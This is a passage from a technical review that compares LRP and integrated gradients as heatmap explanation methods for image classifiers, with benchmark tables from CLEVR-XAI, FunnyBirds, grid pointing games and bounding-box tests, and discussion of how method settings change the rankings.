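| Simple, about colour | Target | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Simple | All objects | 6.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Complex | Unique | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Complex | Unique first-non-empty | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
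| Complex | Union | 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Complex | All objects | 6.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

LRP scores higher than IG whenever the mask covers only some of the objects. The gap narrows as the mask covers more objects, and for mass accuracy it disappears once the mask covers all of them.

Subtracting the rows for simple questions shows how each method distributes its relevance. LRP places 85% on the target, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background, while IG places 71%, 26% and 3%. The methods differ mainly in how much relevance they place on the wrong object, since both place little on the background.

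The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a heatmap that ignored the network and spread relevance evenly over the image would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. One that marked all objects equally and nothing else would get roughly 0.16 against the target mask. Both methods score far above 0.16, so their heatmaps do depend on the question.

The scores against the mask of all objects are much weaker evidence. Because the objects sit on a plain grey plane, an edge detector that doesn't use the network would also mark mostly the objects. Arras and colleagues call this comparison a weak sanity check.

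The gap between LRP and IG on the target is too large to be due to the random choice of questions, since each average covers some 39,000 correctly answered simple questions and has an uncertainty of only about 0.001. Squaring doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap in rank accuracy is even larger. IG's mass accuracy also varies more across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.27 compared with 0.17 for LRP. IG's median of 0.81 is well above its average of 0.71, so a minority of questions with very poor IG heatmaps accounts for part of the gap.

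Small objects seem to account for part of LRP's lead in rank accuracy, which shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels. The average small target has 189 pixels, so a few dozen noisy pixels elsewhere in the image can push much of the target out of the top ranks.

Of the nine other methods, only Excitation Backprop, at 0.80, has a higher mass accuracy on the target than IG. It is the same as LRP with the α1β0-rule in every layer. Guided Backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through the ReLUs, gets 0.58, and Gradient × Input gets 0.43.

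### The effect of the settings

These scores come from the best settings, and other settings give quite different results. With a black baseline, IG's mass accuracy on the target is only 0.27, and its rank accuracy drops from 0.53 to 0.27. The loss in mass accuracy is about three times the gap between LRP and IG. A third baseline, the average of all training images, does almost as well as the average colour.

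The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula for IG may explain why a black baseline does so badly here. Objects cover about 16% of a scene on average, and the rest is grey plane. With a grey baseline, the factor is close to zero across the plane, so noise in the gradients there has almost no effect on the heatmap. With a black baseline, the factor is not close to zero there, so the same noise appears in the heatmap over an area about five times as large as all the objects together.

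Arras and colleagues expect that Gradient × Input would have done better if they had first subtracted the average colour from the pixel values, because the plane's values would then have been near zero.

LRP depends on its settings just as much. It did very poorly when the ε-rule was used in every layer. This fits the mathematics of the previous section, since with a small ε the rule nearly reproduces Gradient × Input in a ReLU network. Gradient × Input scored 0.43 with squared gradients and lower without them, so the ε-rule should score no higher than about 0.43.

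Using the ε-rule in only the last three layers made little difference, but using it in all fully connected layers, including those that process pairs of positions, consistently lowered the scores. The input rule matters less, since Excitation Backprop and the best LRP setting differed by only 0.05.

The settings alone can therefore reverse the result. LRP does far better than IG when IG uses a black baseline, but IG does better when it uses a grey baseline and LRP applies the ε-rule in every layer.

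### Reasons for caution about CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues chose settings such as the pooling on the same simple questions for which they report scores. They acknowledge that a user normally has no ground truth for doing this. Luck can hardly have inflated the scores, because there were so many questions and so few settings. The larger problem is that the scores show how well a method can do with the right setting, not what a user who has to guess should expect.

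LRP also had more options than IG. It had four arrangements of rules in the hidden layers, several input rules and two ways of handling batch normalisation, while IG had three baselines.

The complex questions are only a partial check. Arras and colleagues kept the settings from the simple questions, and LRP's lead stayed about the same, but they also reused the scenes and the network. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a cleaner procedure, tuning the settings of all methods on one part of the data and comparing the methods on another.

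The grey baseline may also have lowered IG's score. Grey is one of the eight object colours, and IG gives little relevance to a pixel that matches the baseline. If every grey target had a mass accuracy of zero, IG's average over the other seven colours would be 0.81, which would close most of the 0.14 gap. The true effect is surely smaller, because rendered objects have highlights and shaded sides that don't match the baseline. Scores broken down by colour would show how large it is.

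A more basic worry is that the α1β0-rule may do worse on an ordinary classifier, where its heatmaps look much the same for every class. CLEVR-XAI can't reveal this weakness, because its heatmaps explain only the answer that the network gave. They differ between questions, but the question changes the network's activations, and the heatmaps can reflect that change even if the rule doesn't distinguish between classes. Arras and colleagues accept that composites do better on image classifiers for this reason, so their best LRP setting is not a good choice for photographs.

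The network also has only 12 layers. *When Explanations Lie* argues that the heatmaps of several methods, including LRP, stop depending on a network's upper layers as relevance passes down through many layers. Arras and colleagues saw no sign of this in their network, but they say it may become serious in very deep ones. Their ranking of methods also contradicts the results of some earlier tests that randomise a network's weights.

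All the scores come from a single trained network, so they do not show how much the gap would change after retraining. Samek, the senior author, co-invented LRP, which may have affected how many variants of each method the group thought to try. His role is no reason to doubt the numbers, and the group has published its data and code.

Using the masks also assumes that other objects had no influence on the answer. This is plausible for questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object, and the scores for these questions are close to those for other questions. But a Relation Network processes every object together with every other one, so a blue cube next to the target could raise or lower the logit for "brown". A heatmap that gave the cube some relevance would then be faithful. The 26% of IG's relevance that lies on other objects could be noise, or could partly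 reflect what the network did.

### Removing parts of an object in FunnyBirds

Removing an object from an image and running the network again can show whether the object influenced the answer. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) applies this test to image classification with cartoon birds built from interchangeable parts: 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Fifty of the 2,592 possible combinations serve as species. A program renders each bird from a random viewpoint, with random lighting and background objects that carry no information about the species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

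The program can draw the same bird without its beak, so a part can be removed without painting over pixels. Hesse and colleagues also removed parts at random in half of the training images, which avoids the objection that altered test images are unlike anything in the training data.

To compare a heatmap with these removals, they add up the relevance within each part. A part counts as important if it holds more than a certain percentage of the total relevance. They then run six tests:

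- **Sufficient parts:** do the important parts include a set that is enough to identify the species?
- **Preservation:** does the network still predict the same species when only the important parts remain?
- **Deletion:** does the prediction change when the important parts are gone?
- **Distraction:** does the heatmap leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%?
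- **Order of parts:** do the parts with more relevance cause a larger drop in the logit when removed?
- **Target sensitivity:** given two other species that each share two different parts with the bird, does the heatmap for each species favour the parts that belong to it?

The fifth test uses the rank correlation $\rho$ between relevance and logit drop, rescaled to $(1 + \rho)/2$. A heatmap that orders all five parts correctly scores 1. One that swaps the two most important parts scores 0.95, and one that puts the most important part last but orders the other four correctly scores 0.5.

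Hesse and colleagues tested both LRP and IG on only one network, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention layers. They used a version of LRP that Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed for such networks. They also trained the network a second time and measured how much IG's scores changed.

| Test on ViT-B/16 | LRP for transformers | IG | Change in IG's score after retraining |
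|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient parts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Preservation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Deletion | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Distraction | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Order of parts | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Overall score | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

LRP does better than integrated gradients on five tests and equally well on one, but most of its leads are no larger than the change in score that retraining the network causes. The exception is the test on the order of parts, where its lead of 0.09 is about three times that change. This comparison is rough because both methods explain the same trained network, so retraining might raise or lower both scores together.

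Even there, neither method does well. Undoing the rescaling gives a correlation of 0.48 for LRP and 0.30 for IG. Hesse and colleagues found the same weakness in all the methods they examined. Heatmaps tend to mark the right parts but don't reliably show which part matters most. Hesse and colleagues add that one number per part may be too simple to describe how a network combines the parts.

Squaring relevance or taking its absolute value discards its sign. When Hesse and colleagues took the absolute values of IG for ViT-B/16 on FunnyBirds, IG's target sensitivity dropped from 0.91 to 0.74, although its scores for sufficient parts, preservation and deletion rose. They suspect that negative relevance identifies the parts that do not belong to a species. A user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another should probably keep the sign, even if that lowers a localisation score.

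Hesse and colleagues work at TU Darmstadt and did not develop LRP or IG, though they had earlier designed a type of network for which IG has an exact formula. They also ran IG on two convolutional networks, with overall scores of 0.85 on VGG-16 and 0.81 on ResNet-50, but did not run LRP on either. The LRP setting that performed best in CLEVR-XAI was therefore not tested in FunnyBirds. LRP outperformed IG in both benchmarks, but the versions of LRP differed so much that the FunnyBirds result does little to confirm the CLEVR-XAI result.

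### Noisy backgrounds

The background in CLEVR-XAI is a uniform plane, which suits IG once the baseline is grey. Photographs and medical scans lack such a background. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the background in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*. They generated images with artificial lesions at known positions, once on computer-generated noise and once on slices of brain scans. The heatmaps varied strongly between methods and between the two backgrounds, so a ranking of methods from one kind of background may well not hold for another.

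Noise can also make the ground-truth mask misleading. In each small image of XAI-TRIS, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, a Tetris-like shape made of four squares appears on a noisy background. The class determines the shape, so the shape is the ground truth. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses 40,000 of these images, each 64 × 64 pixels, together with brain scans that contain artificial lesions. Both datasets were designed to test how explanation methods deal with suppressor variables, which are inputs that reveal nothing about the class on their own but help a model cancel noise in other inputs.

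The ground-truth mask can leave out pixels that the model needs. For example, let $x_1 = s + n$ be a pixel on the shape, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise, and let $x_2 = n$ be a pixel beside it with the same noise. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly by using $x_2$ to cancel the noise, but the mask contains only $x_1$.

With a signal of 1, the output is always 1, whatever the noise. The relevances follow directly from the formulas of the two methods:

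| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | IG with baseline 0, and LRP with the basic rule | LRP with the α1β0-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 for $x_1$, −2 for $x_2$ | 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ | 0 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ |

If the experimenter drops negative relevance, the mass accuracy is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, for both methods and all the rules shown. The model computes the same difference in both rows, and only the sign of the noise differs. In the second row, the α1β0-rule even gives all of the relevance to the pixel outside the mask.

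Whether a low score in this situation is the method's fault depends on what the heatmap is supposed to show. Including $x_2$ is right if the heatmap should show what the model used, but wrong if it should show where the shape is, because $x_2$ contains no trace of the shape. CLEVR-XAI largely avoids this conflict by keeping its background uniform, whereas a photograph can contain many pixels that help a classifier in this indirect way.

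## Tests on grids of photographs

Researchers can partly get around the missing ground truth for photographs by tiling pictures of different classes into one image. If a grid shows a tiger cat, a basketball game, a sailing boat and a teapot, the evidence for "basketball" should lie in the basketball photograph, whether the network relied on the ball, the court or the players. The whole cell serves as the ground-truth mask, so researchers don't have to draw boxes around objects.

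### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, turns this idea into a score. The experimenter chooses photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, arranges them in a grid in which no class appears twice, and computes one heatmap per class. The localisation score for the class in cell $i$ is the share of all positive relevance that lies in that cell:

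$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} R_p^{+}}{\sum_{p} R_p^{+}} .$$

If the four cells hold positive relevance of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the class in the first cell scores 0.6. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.11 on a 3 × 3 grid. Negative relevance counts as zero, which matters a lot when comparing LRP with IG.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele used the game to compare a dozen methods, including LRP and IG, neither of which they developed. Their main experiments use VGG19 and ResNet152, trained on ImageNet, and photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. For each network, they built 500 grids of 2 × 2 photographs, which gave 2,000 heatmaps per method. Five other networks showed similar trends.

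For LRP, they mainly used the ε-rule with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layers, the α1β0-rule in the convolutional layers and the box rule at the input. They took IG from a standard software library and do not state its baseline or number of integration steps. The missing baseline matters because IG did much worse with a black baseline in CLEVR-XAI. For all methods, they summed relevance over the colour channels.

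### Disconnecting the cells

In GridPG the network processes the entire grid at once, so every cell can influence every logit. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. Covering parts of either dog changed the logit for one of the breeds, presumably because the two dogs look alike. A heatmap that marked both dogs would be correct but would score lower.

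To rule this out, Rao and colleagues designed the DiFull setting, where they pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own classification head (the layers that turn features into logits). Pixels in other cells then cannot affect that cell's logit, so any relevance assigned to them is an error. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, which catches methods that mark everything typical of a class, whether or not the network used it for that logit.

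A less strict setting, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid. A little information can then leak in from neighbouring cells, because each position in the last convolutional layer depends on an area of the image that may cross a cell border. For both settings, Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 heatmaps per method from 1,000 grids.

LRP and IG both score almost perfectly in DiFull, since neither passes anything back through a connection that doesn't exist. The results in DiPart are very similar. DiFull does expose a flaw in Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Grad-CAM marks both photographs of the repeated class, although only one of them can influence the logit.

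But LRP's near-perfect score in DiFull depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra neurons to VGG19. One neuron adds up the activations from all the disconnected cells, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed the next layer with the same weight, so their contributions cancel and every prediction stays the same.

The α1β0-rule still sends relevance through the positive neuron. If the correct cell contributes 2 and the extra neurons contribute 50 and −50, the correct cell gets 2/52 of the relevance, or about 4%. In the actual experiment, almost all the relevance moved to cells that could not have affected the output. IG's heatmap would stay the same, because IG is implementation invariant. Such a network would not arise by accident in training, and we cannot infer from this example how often the rule misleads on ordinary networks.

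### Comparing methods at the same layer

On ordinary grids, LRP localises well at the input layer, while IG is close to chance, with its positive relevance almost as likely to lie outside the correct cell as inside it. An earlier conference version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), reported that all the backpropagation methods it tested did poorly at the input, but it did not include LRP, which turned out to be the exception.

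Grad-CAM does well on grids too, but it normally explains only the last few layers of a network, whereas LRP and IG usually trace the output back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that methods should be compared at the same depth. They treat the lower part of the network as preprocessing, divide the logit among the activations at a chosen layer, and enlarge the resulting coarse map to the size of the grid. They do this at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

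Rao and colleagues publish the localisation scores only as plots, so the table describes them in words. The pattern is the same for VGG19 and ResNet152. Every LRP row except the last uses the γ-rule instead of the α1β0-rule in the convolutional layers.

| Method on GridPG | Input | Middle layer | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | close to chance | poor | good, similar to Grad-CAM |
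| LRP, γ = 0, 0.001 or 0.01 | poor | somewhat better | good |
| LRP, γ = 0.1 or 0.25 | high | high | high |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | high | high | high |

IG improves steadily with depth in all seven networks and roughly matches LRP at the last convolutional layer. This match is almost inevitable on ResNet152, because only an averaging step and one linear layer separate that layer from the logit. For a linear function and a baseline of zero, IG, Gradient × Input and the basic LRP rule all assign each activation a score equal to its value times its weight.

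Applying IG at this depth gives a cleaner but coarser map. It shows which region of the last feature maps raised the logit, but not how the network computed those features from the pixels.

### Why the LRP rules matter so much

The best LRP settings outperformed every other method in the study, but this lead depended entirely on the rule used for the convolutional layers. With γ at zero, LRP scored about as poorly as IG at the input. Its score became high somewhere between γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1.

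Rao and colleagues explain this by the sign of the relevance. Suppose a neuron in the last convolutional layer lies in the wrong cell and has a relevance of −3 because it is evidence against the class. It receives contributions of 13 and −10 from the layer below. The basic rule turns its −3 into relevances of −13 and 10, and the 10 counts as an error in the grid score. The α1β0-rule passes down only −3, which does not affect the score. Over many layers, the basic rule fills the wrong cells with positive relevance, while the α1β0-rule keeps the signs from the last convolutional layer.

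LRP's high score at the input may therefore mostly reflect how well relevance localises near the output. Rao and colleagues accept this and point out that the best settings ignore negative contributions in the intermediate layers. A heatmap can highlight the right cell while leaving out part of what the network computed, so the result is weaker evidence for LRP than the size of its lead suggests.

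LRP heatmaps also depend on the network's architecture and how it is written. ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which users can handle in several ways that give different heatmaps. Rao and colleagues merged these layers with the neighbouring ones, a form of canonisation.

### Smoothing the heatmaps of integrated gradients

IG's heatmaps at the input look noisy, and Rao and colleagues found that blurring them helps a great deal. They replaced each pixel's relevance with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide with a standard deviation of $K/4$.

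This can work because the heatmap already contains the information needed to identify the correct cell, but the score discards negative values before they can cancel the noise. Suppose each cell has four pixels, with relevances of 3, −1, 3 and −1 in the correct cell and 2, −2, 2 and −2 in each of the other three. The positive relevance is 6 in the correct cell and 12 elsewhere, so the score is 0.33. Averaging within each cell gives 1 for every pixel in the correct cell and 0 everywhere else, which raises the score to 1.

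On VGG19, IG at the input, smoothed with a kernel of size $K = 257$, scores higher than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Larger kernels generally give higher scores. But each cell is 224 pixels wide, so a heatmap this blurred can show which photograph is the right one but very little detail within it. Some relevance also leaks across cell borders, which slightly lowers the score in DiFull.

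Smoothing helped IG on every network for which Rao and colleagues describe the effect, but it helped Gradient × Input on only some. They also measured the rank correlation, across grids, between each method's scores and those of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. The table gives these correlations without smoothing and with the smoothing kernel that raised them most.

| Method at the input | VGG19, no smoothing | VGG19, best kernel | ResNet152, no smoothing | ResNet152, best kernel |
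|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A high correlation means that two methods succeed and fail on the same grids, but it doesn't show that either is right. The gain is clearly smaller on ResNet152 for both methods.

Batch normalisation, which ResNet152 has and the standard VGG19 lacks, seems to cause the difference in Gradient × Input. When Rao and colleagues used a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, smoothing no longer systematically improved Gradient × Input. Averaging Gradient × Input over a small region summarises what that region contributed, as long as the biases account for little of the logit. Batch normalisation centres the activations around zero, which makes the signs of individual contributions almost random and shifts the evidence for or against the class into the biases.

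IG probably suffers less because completeness leaves no share to the biases, so averaging has more to recover.

Rao and colleagues also compared blurring with SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and averages the resulting heatmaps. On VGG11 and ResNet18, blurring IG heatmaps gave clearly better grid scores and needed no additional passes through the network. A user who wants to find a region with IG can therefore try blurring with little extra computation.

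### Mosaics with two photographs of the target class

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center ran a similar test in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021). Each of their mosaics contains two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, in random positions. Their Focus score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the two photographs of the target class, so relevance spread at random would score about 0.5.

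Their LRP setting uses the same types of rule as the main setting of Rao and colleagues, who adopted it from this group. For IG, they used a black baseline and 30 integration steps. They tested three networks on four datasets, which were Dogs vs. Cats, MAMe (artworks), MIT67 (indoor scenes) and ImageNet. The number of mosaics per network ranged from 200 for Dogs vs. Cats to 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | AlexNet: LRP | AlexNet: IG | VGG16: LRP | VGG16: IG | ResNet-18: LRP | ResNet-18: IG |
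|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| MAMe | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| MIT67 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

LRP scores higher in all twelve comparisons, and Arias-Duart and colleagues call IG's explanations almost random. LRP's lead ranges from 0.07 for VGG16 on MIT67 to 0.47 for ResNet-18 on Dogs vs. Cats. On some networks, LRP's scores also vary much more between mosaics than IG's do. For AlexNet on MIT67, the standard deviation is 0.25 for LRP and 0.07 for IG. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that LRP works very well for accurate classifiers and becomes less reliable for weak ones.

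This explanation fits Dogs vs. Cats, where all three networks are at least 96% accurate. It fits ImageNet less well, because LRP scores higher on ResNet-18 than on VGG16 even though ResNet-18 is slightly less accurate. The architecture seems to matter too. IG also does best with ResNet-18 on every dataset except Dogs vs. Cats, which would be consistent with gradients shattering more slowly in networks with skip connections.

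IG might have done better with another baseline or more steps, but Arias-Duart and colleagues tried only one setting of each method on the mosaics.

### How training the last layer changes the result

Schiele co-authored both later grid studies that include LRP and IG. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using one of two objectives. They then ran the grid pointing game on 500 grids of 3 × 3 photographs, where the chance score is 0.11. IG used 50 integration steps, and LRP used a composite of the ε-rule, the γ-rule and the box rule.

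The usual objective, cross-entropy, compares the classes through softmax, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The table covers one network whose lower layers learned from labelled photographs and three whose lower layers learned without labels, using MoCov2, BYOL and DINO.

| Training of the lower layers | Objective for the last layer | LRP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
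| With labels | Cross-entropy | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| With labels | Binary cross-entropy | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| MoCov2 | Binary cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| BYOL | Binary cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| DINO | Binary cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Changing only the last layer reverses the ranking of the two methods on the network trained with labels. Without smoothing, IG also scores far above chance on the other three networks and beats LRP on one of them. The claim that IG is nearly random on grids therefore doesn't hold for every classifier.

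The training objective matters because of the softmax step. If two classes have logits of 8 and 3, adding 20 to both gives 28 and 23 and leaves their probabilities unchanged. But a heatmap for the first class now distributes a total of 28, and 20 of that has nothing to do with what distinguishes the classes. Binary cross-entropy penalises this shift, but cross-entropy does not. Gairola and colleagues constructed two last layers that give identical probabilities for every image, yet in their example LRP scored 0.66 with one and 0.12 with the other.

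The same problem affects IG, because the shift changes the function that IG explains. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, since the two networks produce the same probabilities but different logits.

LRP's score of 0.09 is hard to reconcile with the high scores that Rao and colleagues report for a similar composite on ResNets trained with labels. The scores may differ because cross-entropy doesn't determine the shift, so separately trained last layers may have different shifts. Grid size and the exact LRP settings may also contribute.

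### Grids with added noise

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues tested whether the most relevant pixels stay the same when the image changes imperceptibly. They added random noise to each image 100 times and recorded which pixels ranked among the top $K$ percent each time. A pixel counts as certified if a statistical test indicates that it falls on the same side of this cut-off in more than 75% of noisy copies. Their certified grid score is the share of certified top pixels that lie in the correct cell.

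With ResNet-18 on 100 grids of 2 × 2 photographs, LRP had the highest ordinary grid score of all twelve methods at the input layer. IG ranked ahead of LRP on the certified score at the standard noise level, but almost none of IG's pixels could pass the certification test. The certified score counts only pixels that pass, so if ten pass and nine are in the correct cell, the score is 0.9 even if the heatmap as a whole is unstable. LRP was the second most stable method at the input, so its lower certified score is based on far more pixels.

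### Limits of grid tests

Classes can share features. Arias-Duart and colleagues show a mosaic in which the Grad-CAM heatmap for "peacock" marks the head of an iguana, which has a round scale on its cheek that resembles the eye spots on a peacock's feathers. If the network responds to round spots, the heatmap is right but gets a lower grid score. This problem applies to any explanation method. Choosing confidently classified photographs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a photograph confidently classified as "iguana" can still contain some evidence for "peacock".

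DiFull avoids the problem by cutting the connections, but it makes the task so easy that LRP and IG both pass. The two methods' results therefore differ only in the setting where the correct answer is least certain.

A grid is unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that each cell is an unaltered photograph and that only the borders are unusual. This is an advantage over tests that paint over pixels. But in deep networks, a neuron in the upper layers can respond to an area that spans several cells, and the training photographs did not combine objects such as a teapot and a sailing boat in this way. This alone may make heatmaps better or worse on grids than on single photographs.

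The score also ignores where in the cell the relevance lies. A heatmap scores 1 whether it covers the entire basketball photograph evenly, marks only the ball, or marks only an empty corner of the court. A doctor who wants to know which spot on a scan led to a diagnosis needs much finer localisation.

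## Finding objects in single photographs

Tests on single photographs measure localisation more finely than grid tests do. Annotators have drawn boxes around the objects in large collections such as ImageNet and Pascal VOC, so researchers can score heatmaps on the kind of picture the network was trained on. The ground truth is weaker, however, because nobody knows how much the classifier relied on the object in the box.

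### Three localisation scores

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest relevance. If that pixel lies inside the object's bounding box, the heatmap counts as a hit. A method's score is its share of hits over all images.

The bounding-box score is the fraction of the $n$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the object's bounding box, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box. It is the same as the rank accuracy of CLEVR-XAI, except that it uses a box instead of the object's outline.

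The energy-based pointing game corresponds to mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, which is the share of relevance that falls inside the target. The target can be a bounding box or, more strictly, the object's exact outline.

The three scores can differ a lot for the same heatmap. For example, an image might have ten pixels, four of them inside a box, with the object filling three of those four. The object's pixels have relevances of 6, 2 and 1, the fourth pixel in the box has 0, and the six outside have 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

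| Score | Calculation | Result | Average for a random heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | the highest relevance, 6, lies in the box | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Bounding-box score | two of the top four pixels lie in the box | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Energy-based, with outline | 9 of 20 lies on the object | 0.45 | 0.30 |

### Large objects in the middle of the picture

All three scores rely on the assumption that the classifier used the object and not its surroundings. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a locomotive, where the classifier might use the train tracks underneath. The occlusion test of Kohlbrenner and colleagues supports the assumption only on average. The boxes are also imprecise, since they include some background around every object that isn't rectangular.

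Large objects cause a different problem, because a heatmap can hit them by luck. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, calculate that the average box in their 1,000 photographs covers 59% of the image. Random points should therefore score about 0.59 in the pointing game, and they scored 0.61 in the paper's own test. A centred box of that size spans 77% of the image's width and height, so any heatmap that peaks near the middle will hit it.

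As a result, scores cluster near the maximum, which Nishankar and colleagues call saturation. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods they tested score at least 0.92. Grad-CAM reaches the maximum of 1.00 on three other networks. Its energy-based score on those three is between 0.51 and 0.60 when the target is the object's outline, so roughly half of its relevance lies off the object.

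Large boxes hide differences between methods in other localisation scores too. In the ImageNet test of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the average box covers 55% of the image, and all methods approach the maximum score once the box covers more than half. They therefore also report a weighted score, which divides the share of relevance inside the box by the share of the image that the box covers. If 60% of the relevance lies in a box that covers 20% of the image, the weighted score is 3. If that box covers 60% of the image, the score is 1, the same as for relevance spread evenly over the image.

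### Early results on convolutional networks

The box tests that bear on LRP date from 2019 and 2020, before vision transformers became common. Schulz and colleagues used their test to evaluate their own method, which adds noise to a network's internal features to find which regions the network needs. They tested on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the box covers less than a third of the image, which keeps the score expected by chance low.

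| Method | Bounding-box score, VGG-16 | Bounding-box score, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random heatmap | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| IG | 0.396 | 0.372 |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | 0.397 | not run |
| LRP, α = 0, β = 1, ε = 5 | 0.441 | not run |
| Grad-CAM | 0.399 | 0.465 |
| Their own method, best setting | 0.593 | 0.620 |

LRP with the α1β0-rule ties with IG. LRP leads by 0.045 only in its other setting, which Schulz and colleagues included because it did better on this test. They ran IG with the settings its inventors suggested and did not look for better ones. On the definition given earlier, the better LRP setting also passes relevance only along negative contributions, so its lead is weak evidence of how well LRP works as people normally use it.

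Schulz and colleagues have no LRP results for ResNet-50 because the software they used could not handle skip connections. Other groups have since run LRP on ResNets, as the grid tests show.

Schulz and colleagues also considered scoring methods by the share of relevance inside the bounding box. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient did best by that measure because of a few extreme pixels, although its bounding-box score was only 0.259.

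This comparison does not include composites. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites but left out IG. They compared LRP settings with one another, and their weighted scores differ more clearly between settings than the unweighted shares given earlier.

| Setting of LRP | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| α1β0-rule in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
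| Composite with α = 2 and flat input rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |

On CaffeNet, all four composites tested score between 2.48 and 2.72, so using different rules in different layers matters more than the exact choice of α or input rule. The other study, in which LRP and IG tied, therefore probably did not use LRP's best setting. A composite might well have beaten IG there, but neither group tested this.

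### An LRP rule from 2024

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, did compare a new LRP rule with IG, on ImageNet and Pascal VOC. Their rule, absLRP, passes relevance along positive contributions only, but divides by the size of the neuron's total input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{|z_j| + \varepsilon}\,R_j .$$

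Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and a relevance of 1. One receives 2 from pixel A and −1 from pixel B, and the other receives −5 from A and 6 from B. The α1β0-rule gives each pixel a relevance of 1. Vukadin and colleagues' absLRP assigns 2 to A and 6 to B, because it gives more weight to the larger contributions in the second neuron. The total relevance grows from 2 to 8, so absLRP does not satisfy the conservation property that earlier work used to define LRP.

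Vukadin and colleagues test localisation on mosaics of four photographs, although the images come from the same collections as those in the box tests. The table shows the Focus score on ImageNet, for which chance is 0.5, and a combined score of their own design. The combined score multiplies a measure of localisation in mosaics by a measure of how well the heatmap tracks the network's response when pixels in a single photograph are set to zero.

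| Method | Focus, VGG-16 | Focus, ResNet-50 | Combined, VGG-16 | Combined, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.57 | not run | 0.001 | not run |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | 0.51 | not run | 0.001 | not run |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.120 | 0.283 |
| absLRP | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.272 | 0.272 |

On Pascal VOC, the combined scores are 0.238 for absLRP and 0.004 for IG on VGG-16, and 0.251 and 0.009 on ResNet-50.

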